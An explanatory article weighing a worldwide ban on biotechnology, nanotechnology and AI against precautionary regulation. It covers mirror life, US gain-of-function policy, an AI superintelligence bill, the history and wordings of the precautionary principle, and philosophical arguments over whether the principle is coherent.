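# A worldwide ban on biotechnology, nanotechnology and AI, or precautionary regulation: the arguments for and against

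## What a worldwide ban would mean, and how the debate arose

Governments sometimes have to decide about a technology that may do great good, may do irreversible harm, and has no track record from which to estimate the odds. Biotechnology (the engineering of living things), nanotechnology (the engineering of matter at the scale of molecules) and artificial intelligence (AI) have all raised this problem. Some scientists and campaigners argue that governments should ban the most dangerous of this work worldwide. Others reply that such a ban would sacrifice too many benefits, would need an oppressive state to enforce it, or would fail.

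Mirror life is a current case. Many of the molecules in living things have a handedness, as gloves do, and all known life shares the same handedness in its proteins and DNA. A mirror organism, which nobody has made yet, would have the opposite handedness. Glickstein and colleagues (2026) report in *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life*, written for the research institute RAND, that scientists might make one in the next ten to 30 years and that the result could be catastrophic for human health and ecosystems. Immune systems recognise germs partly by the shape of their molecules, so a mirror bacterium might evade them. The World Health Organization's *Global guidance framework for the responsible use of the life sciences* (2022) defines a hazard as anything with the potential to cause harm, and a risk as a hazard considered together with its likelihood and consequences. Mirror life is a hazard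 by this definition, but nobody knows how likely it is to cause harm.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), a survey of the science to which more than 100 experts contributed, describes an "evidence dilemma" for AI. Early rules may lock in measures that do not work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm. With most technologies, a government can try one course and correct it later, but not when the harm is irreversible. The precautionary principle, a family of rules that permit or require protective action before anyone has proved a harm, is the best-known attempt to say what should be done in such cases.

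### Five responses, from no special rules to a ban

Suppose a laboratory wants to engineer a new soil bacterium that supplies crops with nitrogen.

With no special rules, the laboratory can build the bacterium and spread it on a field whenever it likes, subject only to the laws that apply to every business. Farmers get a useful product as early as possible, but they also encounter any harmful properties early.

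Under liability after harm, a laboratory still needs nobody's permission, but it must pay for any damage, so it has a reason to be careful. This works when victims can trace the damage to its source and the laboratory can afford to pay. Both conditions are harder to meet when the source of the damage is a living thing that copies itself. The campaign *Stop uncontrolled GMM releases!* argues that a modified microbe, once established in the open, can spread far from the release site and cannot be recalled. The campaign is a party to the dispute, but it has a point about recall. Compensation also cannot remedy ruin, a loss from which there is no recovery, such as human extinction.

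Under testing and licensing, a laboratory has to ask the government first. The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Filing a Biotechnology Submission under TSCA* sets out the US rules for "intergeneric" microbes, which combine genetic material from different genera. A company must notify the agency at least 90 days before it puts such a microbe on the market, and must apply at least 60 days before a field test. Approval has so far been much harder to get in the European Union. According to the campaign, the EU has not authorised any modified microbe for commercial release into the environment, and the European Commission now proposes to loosen the rules. Both systems are precautionary regulation, which lets a technology proceed under conditions, strict or lenient, that the government sets before anyone has proved a harm.

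A moratorium is a halt that ends on a set date or when a stated condition is met. The US government has one in force for part of biology. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* reports that on 5 May 2025 the White House issued an executive order on "gain-of-function" research, which gives an organism new or stronger traits. The order suspended federally funded experiments that might turn out to be dangerous research of this kind. Under the U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the suspension lasts until the funding agencies have issued their guidance and set up a new system of review. An affected laboratory can keep its plans because it knows what has to happen before work resumes, but it does not control when that happens. If the condition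 is never met, the moratorium is in effect a ban.

A ban is a prohibition with no end date, and the same policy contains something close to one. It rules out federal funding for research that could have serious consequences for society and that seeks, or runs a substantial risk of, any of seven outcomes. These include making a biological agent more harmful, helping it resist treatment or spread, and bringing back an extinct one. The policy also rules out funding for the creation of mirror organisms. The nitrogen bacterium would probably be unaffected, whereas a project to make bird flu spread more easily would permanently lose its federal funding. Infectious disease experts warned in Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) that limits on carefully regulated research could leave the country less ready for the next outbreak.

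Even so, a refusal to pay for research is weaker than a law against it. A laboratory with private money and no federal grants may continue the work. The policy strongly encourages it to adopt equivalent oversight, and failure to do so may count against it if it later seeks federal funds. The U.S. Government acknowledges in a footnote that stopping all such work by American institutions would take further legislation. A worldwide ban would require every country to have a law that binds private and public laboratories alike, and some way for countries to check that the others enforce it.

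Real proposals often combine several of these steps. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar put forward an AI bill that contains a ban, a moratorium and a licensing scheme (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, Associated Press). It would permanently prohibit superintelligence, usually understood as AI that far exceeds human ability across nearly all intellectual tasks. It would also pause work on the most advanced systems until a new federal department had written safety rules, and after that developers would need federal approval to deploy them. Some violations would carry up to 20 years in prison. Cappelletti considers the bill unlikely to pass Congress.

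A ban's strictness is also separate from its breadth. A permanent ban on mirror bacteria would be stricter than a one-year moratorium on every use of genetic engineering, but it would do far less damage to research because it would leave nearly all of biology alone. People who say they are for or against "a ban" often have bans of very different breadth in mind.

### Where a ban would bite

A technology is dual-use if people can use it for both beneficial and harmful ends. WHO defines the term more narrowly, as the knowledge, methods or products of peaceful research that someone may appropriate for harmful purposes. It reserves the label "dual-use research of concern" for work that a person could easily misapply with little or no modification. An accidental leak is a different problem from dual use in WHO's sense, although one experiment can raise both. James Hughes (2007), in *Global Technology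 Regulation and Potentially Apocalyptic Technological Threats*, gives the example of Australian researchers who were trying to make a viral contraceptive for mice and accidentally made a mousepox virus that killed every mouse. WHO's *Questions and answers on governing dual-use research* (2026) notes that many researchers may not fully recognise when their work has dual-use potential.

Banning a dual-use technology means giving up its benefits too. *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (Ireland, 2026) explains that mirror-image molecules might lead to more effective medicines, and that they do not reproduce. The danger lies in a whole mirror organism. A government would have to draw a line somewhere between the molecule and the organism, and it can do so at three different stages of the work.

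A ban on use is the least restrictive kind. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 forbade the use of germ weapons in war but left countries free to make and store them. Under such a ban, the laboratory could build its bacterium and study it indoors but never release it.

A ban on development forbids making the technology. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans the development of biological weapons but allows work with the same germs for peaceful purposes such as vaccines. Under a ban on development, the laboratory could not build the bacterium, though its scientists could still think about how to do so.

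The software designer Bill Joy (2000), in *Why the future doesn't need us*, called a ban on knowledge "relinquishment", meaning giving up a technology by giving up the research that leads to it. A milder version restricts publication. Hughes recounts that in 2005 Joy and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who agreed on little else, jointly condemned the decision to put the genome of the 1918 influenza virus online and asked for international agreements to limit such publications.

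A ban that applies at an earlier stage of research gives dangerous projects fewer chances to get past it, but it also prohibits more harmless work. The US policy of 2026 allows scientists to design a novel biological agent on a computer, and to write the software that does the designing, unless the work involves a foreign country or institution on a list of concern. The prohibition applies once someone proposes to build the agent. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) identifies the same gap, noting that the policy alludes to the risks of AI in biology and sets up a group to monitor them but does not forbid the use of AI in hazardous projects. Whether the policy draws the line in the right place depends on how hard it remains to turn a design into an organism, because the easier that becomes, the more of the danger lies in the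 design itself.

### Why three technologies share one debate

Fear that a new technology would end civilisation, and calls for world control to prevent it, are older than biotechnology, nanotechnology or AI. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* traces them to the years after the First World War. In a parliamentary debate of 1932, the British politician Clement Attlee proposed putting civil aviation under international control because he thought air war would otherwise wipe out civilisation. The essay follows the pattern through nuclear fallout, overpopulation and resource depletion to AI, and notes that civilisation has survived. This is a fair reason to distrust the mood in which such predictions spread, but it is weaker evidence about any particular prediction, which the essay grants people should judge on its own reasoning. Some of the predictions also failed partly because people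 acted on them. Smog and river pollution, for example, eased in rich countries after governments required industry to install cleaner equipment.

People came to debate biotechnology, nanotechnology and AI together because the three seemed to share two features that earlier dangers lacked. The first is that their products might multiply or improve without further human effort. Microbes already reproduce, and the nanotechnologists of the 1980s and 1990s imagined molecular manufacturing, in which programmable machines, some of which might copy themselves, would build products atom by atom. An AI system able to do AI research might help to build a better successor. The second feature is that many more people might be able to use them destructively. Nuclear weapons needed rare materials and the resources of a state, but Joy expected individuals and small groups to be able to cause comparable destruction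 with the new technologies, using knowledge alone. Hughes rejected Joy's remedy but accepted the grouping and most of the alarm.

The grouping now fits some of the three technologies better than others. Engineered microbes exist and reproduce as expected. Self-copying molecular machines of the kind Joy feared remain hypothetical. Training frontier AI, the most capable general models at a given time, takes enormous data centres that small groups don't have, but anyone who obtains a finished model can copy it like any other file. An argument for banning one of the three therefore does not automatically apply to the others.

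### Chronology

- 1972: Governments open the Biological Weapons Convention for signature.
- 1974: Leading molecular biologists call for a halt to certain gene-splicing experiments.
- 1975: A conference at Asilomar, California, replaces the halt with safety rules.
- 1986: The engineer Eric Drexler publishes *Engines of Creation*, on the promise and dangers of molecular manufacturing.
- 1993: Governments open the Chemical Weapons Convention for signature.
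- 2000: Joy calls for relinquishment.
- By 2005: The campaign organisation ETC Group is calling for a moratorium on nanotechnology.
- 2006: A World Trade Organization panel rules against European delays in approving genetically modified crops.
- 2012: The United States adopts an oversight policy for dual-use research of concern.
- 2014: The US government pauses funding for some gain-of-function experiments.
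- 2017: It lifts the pause and substitutes case-by-case review.
- March 2023: An open letter asks AI laboratories to pause their largest training runs for six months.
- November 2023: Governments hold the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park in England.
- August 2024: The European Union's AI Act enters into force.
- December 2024: A group of scientists warns against creating mirror life.
- May 2025: A US executive order targets dangerous gain-of-function research.
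- October 2025: A public statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence.
- July 2026: The United States ends federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research.
- September 2026: Sanders and Casar announce their bill.

### The main positions

Supporters of a ban argue that some technologies, or some branches of them, could do irreversible harm, so the world should give them up rather than wait to find out whether they do. Joy took this view of broad areas of research. *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?* (Cara, 2026) describes scientists who want to ban or heavily restrict one kind of organism.

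Supporters of free development argue that open research and competition will bring the benefits sooner and produce the best defences, and that restriction is therefore dangerous itself. The philosopher Max More made an early case against relinquishment in *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future*, a reply to Joy.

Supporters of targeted regulation would restrict particular products, experiments or capabilities and leave the rest of the field free. Like them, Hughes wants to keep the benefits while controlling the dangers, and he rejects blanket moratoria because he thinks governments "cannot and will not" carry them out. But the global system he proposes instead includes inspections, surveillance of research and, as a last resort, military force, which is much more than many people mean by regulation.

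## What the precautionary principle says

The precautionary principle began in West German law on air pollution. Aronson, in *When I use a word . . . . The Precautionary Principle*, dates it to the 1960s and 1970s. The encyclopedia article *Precautionary Principle* dates it to 1976 legislation and adds that *Vorsorge*, the German word behind it, means "care" as much as "precaution".

The West German government's guidelines on pollutants, the *Leitlinien Umweltvorsorge* (Bundesregierung, 1986), distinguished averting dangers from taking precautions against risks. A danger was a significant harm that experience or science showed to be sufficiently likely, and the state had always had a duty to avert dangers. Precaution began earlier, covering harms too small or too unlikely to count as dangers and harms that nobody could yet estimate. The government had a practical reason for starting so early,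 since a European inventory of existing chemicals was expected to list about 98,000 substances, and scientists knew the long-term effects of low doses for only a few of them.

The government set out to minimise the chemicals' risks while keeping their benefits. It credited them with helping to end famine in Europe and called a return to pre-industrial conditions neither possible nor desirable. Every measure had to be necessary, suited to its purpose and proportionate to the risk. Officials also had to revise emission limits as knowledge and technology advanced.

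### How the wordings differ

The principle spread abroad through agreements on the sea. The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) collects many of the early wordings, which vary despite the shared name. In 1987 the ministers of the North Sea countries agreed that they might have to control the most dangerous substances before "absolutely clear scientific evidence" had established a causal link. In 1990 they promised to act "even where there is no scientific evidence to prove a causal link", which, read literally, requires no evidence at all.

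Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992) is the best-known version of the precautionary principle. Where there are threats of "serious or irreversible damage" to the environment, "lack of full scientific certainty shall not be used as a reason" to postpone cost-effective measures. The philosophers Turner and Hartzell (2004) point out in *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle* that someone who takes no precautions still complies, as long as they do not give scientific uncertainty as their justification. For example, a minister would comply even if they refused to order filters for a power station because the money was needed for hospitals. Principle 15 does begin by requiring states to apply "the precautionary approach" widely, but only "according to their capabilities", and it defines the approach only through the sentence about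 uncertainty.

Six years later, 32 scientists, lawyers, officials and activists met at Wingspread, a conference centre in Wisconsin, and agreed on a more demanding version of the principle. Their statement, which appears in the Science and Environmental Health Network's *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998), calls for precautions against any activity that "raises threats of harm" to the environment or to people's health, even if some of the causal links are unproved. It does not require the harm to be serious or irreversible, or the measures to be cost-effective. The participants wrote as private citizens and bound no government, which may be one reason they could omit the qualifications that diplomats had included at Rio.

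The Wingspread group also wanted the proponent of an activity, "rather than the public", to bear the burden of proof. When the evidence is inconclusive, a product can go on sale if a regulator has to prove it harmful, but not if its maker has to prove it safe. Who bears the burden matters a great deal for new technologies, because the evidence about them is usually inconclusive at first.

The Wingspread statement leaves open how much proof the maker must supply. The Science and Environmental Health Network wrote that those responsible for an activity "must vouch for its harmlessness". No developer could meet that standard if it meant certainty, because no number of safe trials can show that harm will never occur. If it means good evidence from proper tests, drug companies already meet it. German practice is more moderate than either reading. According to *Precautionary principle*, a guide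 from Germany's environment agency, the Umweltbundesamt, the state must have plausible or serious indications of a risk before whoever is causing the risk has to refute them.

Governments brought the principle into biotechnology with the *Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety to the Convention on Biological Diversity* (2000), a treaty on trade in living modified organisms. The importing country must be notified before the first shipment of an organism meant for release into the environment. It may then approve the import, with or without conditions, prohibit it, ask for more information, or give itself more time to decide. The exporter may not treat the country's silence as consent. Uncertainty about the extent of the possible harm "shall not prevent that Party from taking a decision" to avoid or reduce it.

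The protocol therefore allows a country to refuse an organism, whereas the Wingspread statement would require it to act. A country that wants the organism can accept it even if its neighbour refuses it on the same evidence. However, the importing country must base its decision on a risk assessment and, unless it consents unconditionally, must give its reasons. The parties can also jointly exempt organisms that are unlikely to do harm.

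### Damage, evidence and remedy

In 2002, the philosopher Neil Manson offered a way to compare these wordings. As Turner and Hartzell explain, he argued that every version of the principle has three parts: a damage condition (how bad the possible harm must be), a knowledge condition (how much evidence must link the activity to the harm) and a remedy. Carter and Peterson, in *On the Epistemology of the Precautionary Principle*, combine the parts into a conditional: if both conditions are met, the remedy follows. The main versions then look like this.

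| Version | Damage | Evidence | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rio Declaration, 1992 | Serious or irreversible damage to the environment | Less than full certainty | No use of uncertainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures |
| Wingspread statement, 1998 | Any harm to health or the environment | Some causal links unproved | Precautionary measures, with the burden of proof on the proponent |
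| Cartagena Protocol, 2000 | Harm to biological diversity, taking human health into account | Extent of the harm uncertain | Power to refuse an import or attach conditions |
| European Commission, 2000 | Effects that breach society's chosen level of protection | Reasonable grounds for concern after a scientific evaluation | Anything from no measure to a ban, in proportion and open to review |

Changing any one part can make the rule stricter. If the damage condition covers any harm, not just irreversible damage, the rule may apply to a gardener with a small bottle of weedkiller, an example from Turner and Hartzell. The knowledge condition can also be weaker. Manson's sample conditions include a link between the activity and the harm that is reasonable to believe in, one that somebody suspects, and one that is merely possible. Remedies vary too, and Turner and Hartzell distinguish giving up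 the activity from making the harm less likely, reducing its size, and arranging in advance to repair it.

People usually call versions of the principle "weak" or "strong". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, for example, describes Rio's claim as the weaker one. These labels are useful, but they don't show that a rule can be strict in one part and lenient in another. Few people would object if a government funded a study on the faintest suspicion of harm. The controversial rules impose a very severe remedy on very little evidence. Manson called one such rule the "catastrophe principle", since it requires precautions whenever a catastrophe is merely possible, and he objected that the precautions might also lead to catastrophe.

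Under a more plausible rule, the worse the possible damage, the less evidence a government would need before acting. Carter and Peterson see the appeal of this, since restricting an activity on scant evidence seems draconian when little is at stake but sensible when the stakes are catastrophic. But they find two difficulties. First, people disagree about how bad a given harm would be. The loss of a species of Alaskan salmon is grave to a conservation agency but may matter little to a construction company, so somebody has to decide whose view sets the standard of evidence. Second, a regulator can be uncertain both about whether a harm will occur and about how likely it is. A regulator might know for certain that one activity has a 30 per cent chance of wiping out the salmon, and have only flimsy grounds for thinking that another has an 80 per cent chance. A complete rule would have to specify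 which activity is more urgent to restrict.

The first difficulty is smaller for the most extreme dangers in this debate, because almost everyone would count human extinction as grave. But the second is larger, because any estimate, high or low, of the probability of harm from a technology nobody has built is likely to rest on weak grounds.

### One bacterium under three rules

The engineered soil bacterium that supplies crops with nitrogen shows how much depends on which version of the principle is applied. Suppose it has done no harm in greenhouse trials but sometimes passes its new genes to other soil microbes, and some ecologists suspect that over many years this could release too much nitrogen into rivers. They have a plausible mechanism but no estimate of how likely this is.

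A weak version, modelled on the Rio Declaration, applies because the damage to rivers could be irreversible. The government may not cite the missing estimate as a reason to do nothing, but it need only consider cost-effective measures. It allows the bacterium to go on sale next season, but requires a label on every bag identifying the strain and a record from farmers of where they spread it, so that investigators can trace the source if a river shows signs of damage.

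A moderate version of the principle requires reasonable grounds for concern, which the gene transfer provides, and then makes the company produce the evidence on safety. The company gets a licence that starts with a few isolated fields, and it tests the streams nearby. If the results are good, it may sell the bacterium in one region for five years and then apply for renewal. Farmers wait longer and the company pays for the studies, but the product can reach the market.

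Under a strong version of the principle, any possible harm is enough to justify restriction, and the company may release nothing until it has proved the bacterium harmless. Even decades of trials could fail to prove this, because the next field might always differ from those already tested, so the requirement is in practice a ban.

The greenhouse results and the ecologists' suspicions are the same in all three cases. Two officials could read the same file and both sincerely invoke the precautionary principle, yet one could recommend a label and the other a ban.

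### Proportionality and review

The European Commission tried to narrow this range. It published its guidelines in February 2000, when European governments had stopped approving new genetically modified crops, partly to prevent countries from using precaution as disguised protectionism. The Commission wrote that before anyone invokes the principle, officials should identify a possible harmful effect and have scientists evaluate it as fully as the data allow. The principle applies only if that evaluation gives reasonable grounds for concern but cannot settle how large the risk is. This excludes the catastrophe principle, under which a bare possibility is enough. Officials should also take account of minority scientific views if the scientists who hold them are credible and have a good reputation.

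What to do next is a political decision, because it depends on how much risk a society will accept. The European Commission accepted that "the decision to do nothing may be a response in its own right". Funding research or warning the public may also be a response. The Wingspread statement calls for an examination of all the alternatives to a risky activity, "including no action". Here "no action" most naturally means that the activity does not go ahead, which is nearly the opposite of what the Commission meant by doing nothing.

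If a government does act, the measure must be proportional to the level of protection the society has chosen. It should not aim at zero risk, which is rarely achievable. Officials should also consider less restrictive options that would protect people equally well, such as tighter controls, provisional limits or a safer substitute. A ban on the nitrogen bacterium would fail this test if staged licences protected the rivers just as well. But the European Commission also accepted that a total ban may sometimes be the only possible response. Someone who wants to ban mirror bacteria could argue that a ban is proportional because no laboratory controls would give comparable protection.

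Proportionality limits the measures a society can take much more than the level of protection it can choose. A society that chooses a very high level can justify very strict measures, and the test doesn't assess whether that level is too high. The Commission did ask governments to compare the benefits and drawbacks of acting with those of not acting, including drawbacks that can't be priced, but it also said that public health should carry more weight than economic considerations.

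European institutions had already used precaution to justify a ban. During the crisis over BSE, or "mad cow disease", the Commission banned exports of British beef. In a 1998 judgment on the ban, the European Court of Justice ruled that the institutions could protect human health without waiting for the reality and seriousness of the risk to "become fully apparent". The ban was severe for British farmers, but it applied only to beef from one country.

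Putting the burden of proof on the maker does not ban a product. As the European Commission noted, many countries already treat drugs, pesticides and food additives as hazardous until the companies that want to sell them have done the scientific work to show they are safe. Medicines regularly reach patients under this system. The Commission was willing to extend the requirement to other products case by case but refused to make it a general rule.

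The requirement of periodic review is the most relevant to a permanent ban. A precautionary measure may stay in force as long as the data are inconclusive and the risk is too high for society to accept, but governments must re-examine it as the science develops. Similarly, World Trade Organization rules on food safety and on animal and plant health allow a country to adopt a provisional measure on insufficient evidence, but the country must look for better evidence and review the measure within a reasonable time. A ban on these terms is closer to a moratorium, because governments can lift it in response to new knowledge.

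Review also depends on research, which the European Commission expected to continue while a measure was in force. Joy's relinquishment would stop some of that research, including findings that might show the fear to be mistaken. Its supporters can reply that some experiments are too dangerous to run, whatever they might reveal. That may be true of particular experiments, such as building a mirror bacterium to see whether it spreads, but it is much harder to believe of a whole field, because most of the research that would reveal the size of a risk does not require creating the hazard.

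## Whether the precautionary principle contradicts itself

The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects to strong versions of the precautionary principle because refusing a technology may also do harm. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), he concluded that the principle "leads in no direction at all", because it forbids regulation, inaction and everything in between. He returned to the argument in his book *Laws of Fear* (2005).

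The precautionary principle can forbid every option a government has. For example, scientists might edit a rice plant to carry more iron and zinc. The plant may crossbreed with wild relatives and crowd out other plants in wetlands, and it may prevent malnutrition among children who eat little besides rice, but nobody has proved either effect. The principle forbids approving the rice because of the risk to the wetlands, and it forbids refusing the rice because children may stay malnourished who would otherwise have been healthy. It forbids five more years of greenhouse trials, which would prolong the malnutrition and still carry a small chance of escape. It also forbids approval in only one province, which would endanger that province's wetlands and leave children elsewhere without the rice.

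A defender can reply that the principle covers only activities, and that refusing an application isn't an activity. But Koplin, Gyngell and Savulescu (2019), in *Germline gene editing and the precautionary principle*, point out that officials could apply the same test to a ban if the ban threatened human health. A government that considers only the wetlands gets a clear answer because it leaves out the children.

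The objection doesn't apply to the Rio Declaration, since a government could comply with it whether it approved or refused the rice. For the same reason, nobody could use the Declaration alone to require a ban. A campaigner for a ban needs a version of the principle that demands action, which is the kind Sunstein criticizes.

### Why people miss the contradiction

Sunstein uses the psychology of risk to explain why so many people find the strong principle helpful even if it forbids everything. People dislike losses more than they like gains of the same size, a tendency psychologists call loss aversion. Damage to the wetlands would be a loss from the present state, whereas going without better nutrition would be a missed gain, so people give the damage more weight. Many people also believe that nature is basically benign and that danger comes from human meddling.

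People also judge a risk by how easily examples come to mind, which psychologists call the availability heuristic. Sunstein notes that air travel worries the public a lot and heat waves very little. People neglect probability too. In an experiment he cites, participants who faced a possible electric shock or fine thought much more about the outcome than about its likelihood. Someone who pictures a ruined wetland may never ask whether the chance is one in ten or one in a million. People also tend to look at one problem at a time and overlook a regulation's effects elsewhere.

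This is a plausible account of why people apply the principle to one side only, but it doesn't show that they are usually too cautious. Koplin and colleagues consider heritable editing of human embryos. People may fear it too much because it is unfamiliar, or worry too little about harm to descendants because they habitually discount the distant future. Koplin and colleagues cannot tell which bias is stronger. They also describe the legal scholar David Dana's proposal to correct for bias by using the principle to give extra weight to dangers that people habitually underrate, such as climate change. Sunstein himself cites a collection of cases, including asbestos, in which governments reacted too slowly to real risks.

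### Peterson's impossibility result

Sunstein's argument needs a danger on each side. The philosopher Martin Peterson tried to show that the principle fails even when only one kind of catastrophe is at stake. Peterson (2006), in *The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent*, proved two theorems to the effect that no rule for making decisions can combine precaution with certain ordinary standards of rational choice. The more powerful one uses four conditions:

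- Precaution: if two options could lead to equally bad catastrophes, and one is sufficiently more likely to do so, choose the other. The condition ignores negligible chances.
- Dominance: if one option turns out at least as well as another whatever happens, and better in some circumstances, prefer it. Peterson (2007), in *The precautionary principle should not be used as a basis for decision-making*, gives the example of a free pill with no side effects that may or may not cure you. You should take it.
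- Total order: the decision-maker can rank any two options, and the rankings are transitive. If A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Archimedes: some increase in the chance of a catastrophe can be exactly offset by a better chance of a good ordinary outcome instead of a poor one.

Stefánsson (2018), in *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle*, proved a stronger version that drops dominance, keeps only transitivity from the ordering condition, and requires that the benefit "at least" offset the added danger. The change from "exactly" to "at least" answers an objection from the philosopher Daniel Steel. Steel had argued that people who can only sort outcomes into classes such as "good" and "excellent" cannot say what would exactly offset a danger.

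The proof needs only judgements about which outcomes are more likely, but it is easiest to follow with invented percentages. Suppose a government treats a catastrophe as "sufficiently more likely" when its chance is at least one percentage point higher.

1. Farming plan A carries a 1 per cent chance of ecological collapse.
2. Plan B raises the chance to 1.4 per cent but makes good harvests much more likely. By the Archimedes condition, some plan of this kind is at least as good as A. The precaution condition has no bearing yet, because the difference is less than a point.
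3. Plan C improves the harvests again and raises the chance to 1.8 per cent, and plan D does the same and raises it to 2.2 per cent. Each is at least as good as the plan before it.
4. By transitivity, D is at least as good as A.
5. But D's chance of collapse is 1.2 points higher than A's, so the precaution condition ranks A strictly above D, which contradicts step 4.

The trouble comes from ignoring small differences, which add up. A government might avoid it by setting a ceiling on the chance of catastrophe and ranking any plan above the ceiling below any plan under it. Stefánsson shows that this keeps the rankings transitive but violates another condition, that if one option is at least as good as another in every part, it should be at least as good overall. With a ceiling of 1 per cent, a regulator could approve each of three pesticides that carried a 0.4 per cent chance of catastrophe,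 and then have to reject the three together. It could not safely judge each application from farmers separately. This is inconvenient, but regulators already face a similar problem under a cap on total pollution, when they may have to refuse the last factory even though it is no dirtier than the first.

### What the theorem proves

Peterson concludes that precaution should be abandoned because the other conditions are more fundamental. Boyer-Kassem (2017), in *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?*, accepts the logic but rejects some of the premises, above all the Archimedes condition. People who invoke precaution think some outcomes are so bad that no ordinary benefit could make up for them, and the Archimedes condition assumes the opposite. In a second article, *The Precautionary Principle Has Not Been Shown to Be Incoherent* (2017), he writes that such a person is "just being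 inconsistent with something she does not adhere to". On his reading, the theorem shows where precaution differs from cost-benefit analysis, which weighs every harm against every benefit.

Boyer-Kassem also thinks Peterson misdescribes precaution, because his formal condition compares only the most likely route to catastrophe under each option. In an example with Boyer-Kassem's structure but invented percentages, a leaking nuclear plant can be repaired in two ways. The first has a 20 per cent chance of killing the repair team, all from a single scenario. The second could kill them in five different scenarios of roughly 10 per cent each, or about 50 per cent in all. Under Peterson's condition, we would compare 20 with 10 and choose the second method, though it is far more likely to kill the team. Peterson replied that the five scenarios should be merged into one. Boyer-Kassem asked for a general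 rule about which scenarios to merge, since each might involve a different device exploding. Stefánsson avoids most of this problem by applying the condition only where each option has a single possible catastrophe. The principle still fails in these simple cases, which is a problem for a principle meant to be general.

The theorem may also fail to cover the cases where people most want precaution. Peterson's framework starts from a list of possible outcomes, which can leave out a serious harm. Boyer-Kassem mentions the damage that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) did to the ozone layer, which had not been considered at all. Stewart (2025), in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, answers that the list can be vague and provisional, and doubts that any precautionary rule could be useful without such a list.

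Stewart also extends the theorem to cases where nobody can compare some of the likelihoods or values involved. He replaces the Archimedes condition with a much weaker claim, that there is at least one pair of options in which the one with a sufficiently higher chance of catastrophe is still acceptable. His precaution condition says that such an option is never acceptable. The two conditions contradict each other almost immediately, which rather supports Boyer-Kassem's reading. Given the theorem, supporters of precaution have to decide whether they would ever accept a substantially higher chance of catastrophe in return for ordinary benefits, and they can say "never" without contradicting themselves.

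But "never" is a hard rule to follow. Stefánsson points out that most people happily support AI research, which he thinks plausibly raises the chance of catastrophe, because they hope it will reduce traffic deaths and make diagnoses more accurate. A campaigner could fairly reply that most people haven't thought this trade-off through, so their support doesn't show that it is a good one. But Steel, who defends the principle, also accepts some trade-offs, and he notes that its defenders often dismiss the absolute version as a caricature.

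### Repairs tested on two rival catastrophes

Suppose virologists propose a vaccine that spreads from person to person like a cold. It might stop a natural pandemic that would otherwise kill tens of millions of people, but it might also mutate and cause a pandemic itself. Nobody has good estimates of how likely either outcome is.

Sunstein would replace the precautionary principle with one that, as Koplin and colleagues describe it, applies only to catastrophic threats and keeps the measures in proportion to the size and probability of the harm. Taleb (2014) would limit the principle further, to systemic harms that could end in irreversible ruin. Neither restriction resolves the contradiction when the dangers on both sides are equally grave. Releasing the vaccine and refusing it both threaten a catastrophe, so a catastrophe principle without the requirement of proportion forbids both. Sunstein's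 version avoids this because the regulator weighs the two possible pandemics by size and likelihood. Koplin and colleagues object that a principle that only follows cost-benefit analysis adds nothing to it. The weighing also requires estimates that are missing in this case.

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner would use "maximin", which means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad, only under three conditions, which Koplin and colleagues set out. There must be a plausible threat of significant harm, the decision-maker must lack reliable probabilities, and the gains forgone must matter little compared with the dangers avoided. The vaccine doesn't meet the last condition, because rejecting it would mean forgoing protection from a pandemic, so the rule doesn't contradict itself but gives no advice about the vaccine.

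Mirror bacteria fit the conditions much better. The threat has a plausible mechanism, nobody can say how likely it is, and chemists can pursue medicines made from mirror molecules without building a whole organism. Gardiner's rule therefore gives some support to a narrow ban on mirror organisms, but much less to a ban on biotechnology, which would give up large benefits.

Using maximin without the third condition would produce an answer for the vaccine, but not a reliable one. *Unifying ‘the’ Precautionary Principle?* notes that philosophers have also read the principle as "minimax regret", and that the two rules can disagree. Regret here means how much worse an option turns out than the best choice would have been. Suppose these are the deaths:

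| Choice | If the vaccine would turn harmful | If the vaccine would work |
|---|---|---|
| Release it | 100 million | 0 |
| Ban it | 10 million | 95 million |

Maximin and minimax regret both sound cautious, but they disagree here. Maximin favours the ban, because its worst outcome is 95 million deaths, against 100 million for release. Minimax regret favours release, because release at worst causes 90 million more deaths than the ban, while the ban at worst causes 95 million more than release. *There is no core to precaution* goes further, arguing that no single formula can capture precaution, and offers a handful of practices from navigation instead.

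Steel's version deals with Sunstein's objection more directly. It requires that the standard that justifies a precaution must not also rule it out. If a plausible mechanism for catastrophe is enough to ban the vaccine, then a plausible mechanism by which the ban leads to catastrophe is enough to rule out the ban. An outright ban fails this test because natural pandemics have happened. Officials must look for a precaution that passes, such as tests in sealed laboratories alongside work on ordinary vaccines. If the delay might also be catastrophic, there may be no precaution that passes. Officials could then demand stronger evidence for both dangers until only one qualified, and given the record of past pandemics, that might be the danger of refusing the vaccine. Steel's requirement prevents the contradiction, but it also removes the presumption in favour of the ban.

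Others try to restore that presumption by distinguishing harm that people do from harm they fail to prevent. Koplin and colleagues discuss one such proposal, from John Weckert and James Moor's work on nanotechnology, to give extra weight to the duty not to inflict harm. A pandemic caused by the vaccine would then count for more than a natural one. Philosophers dispute the distinction, and nobody has said how much extra weight the duty deserves. The distinction is also less clear for a government than for the virologists. A government that forbids a vaccine does more than fail to prevent harm, because it stops others who are ready to supply the vaccine.

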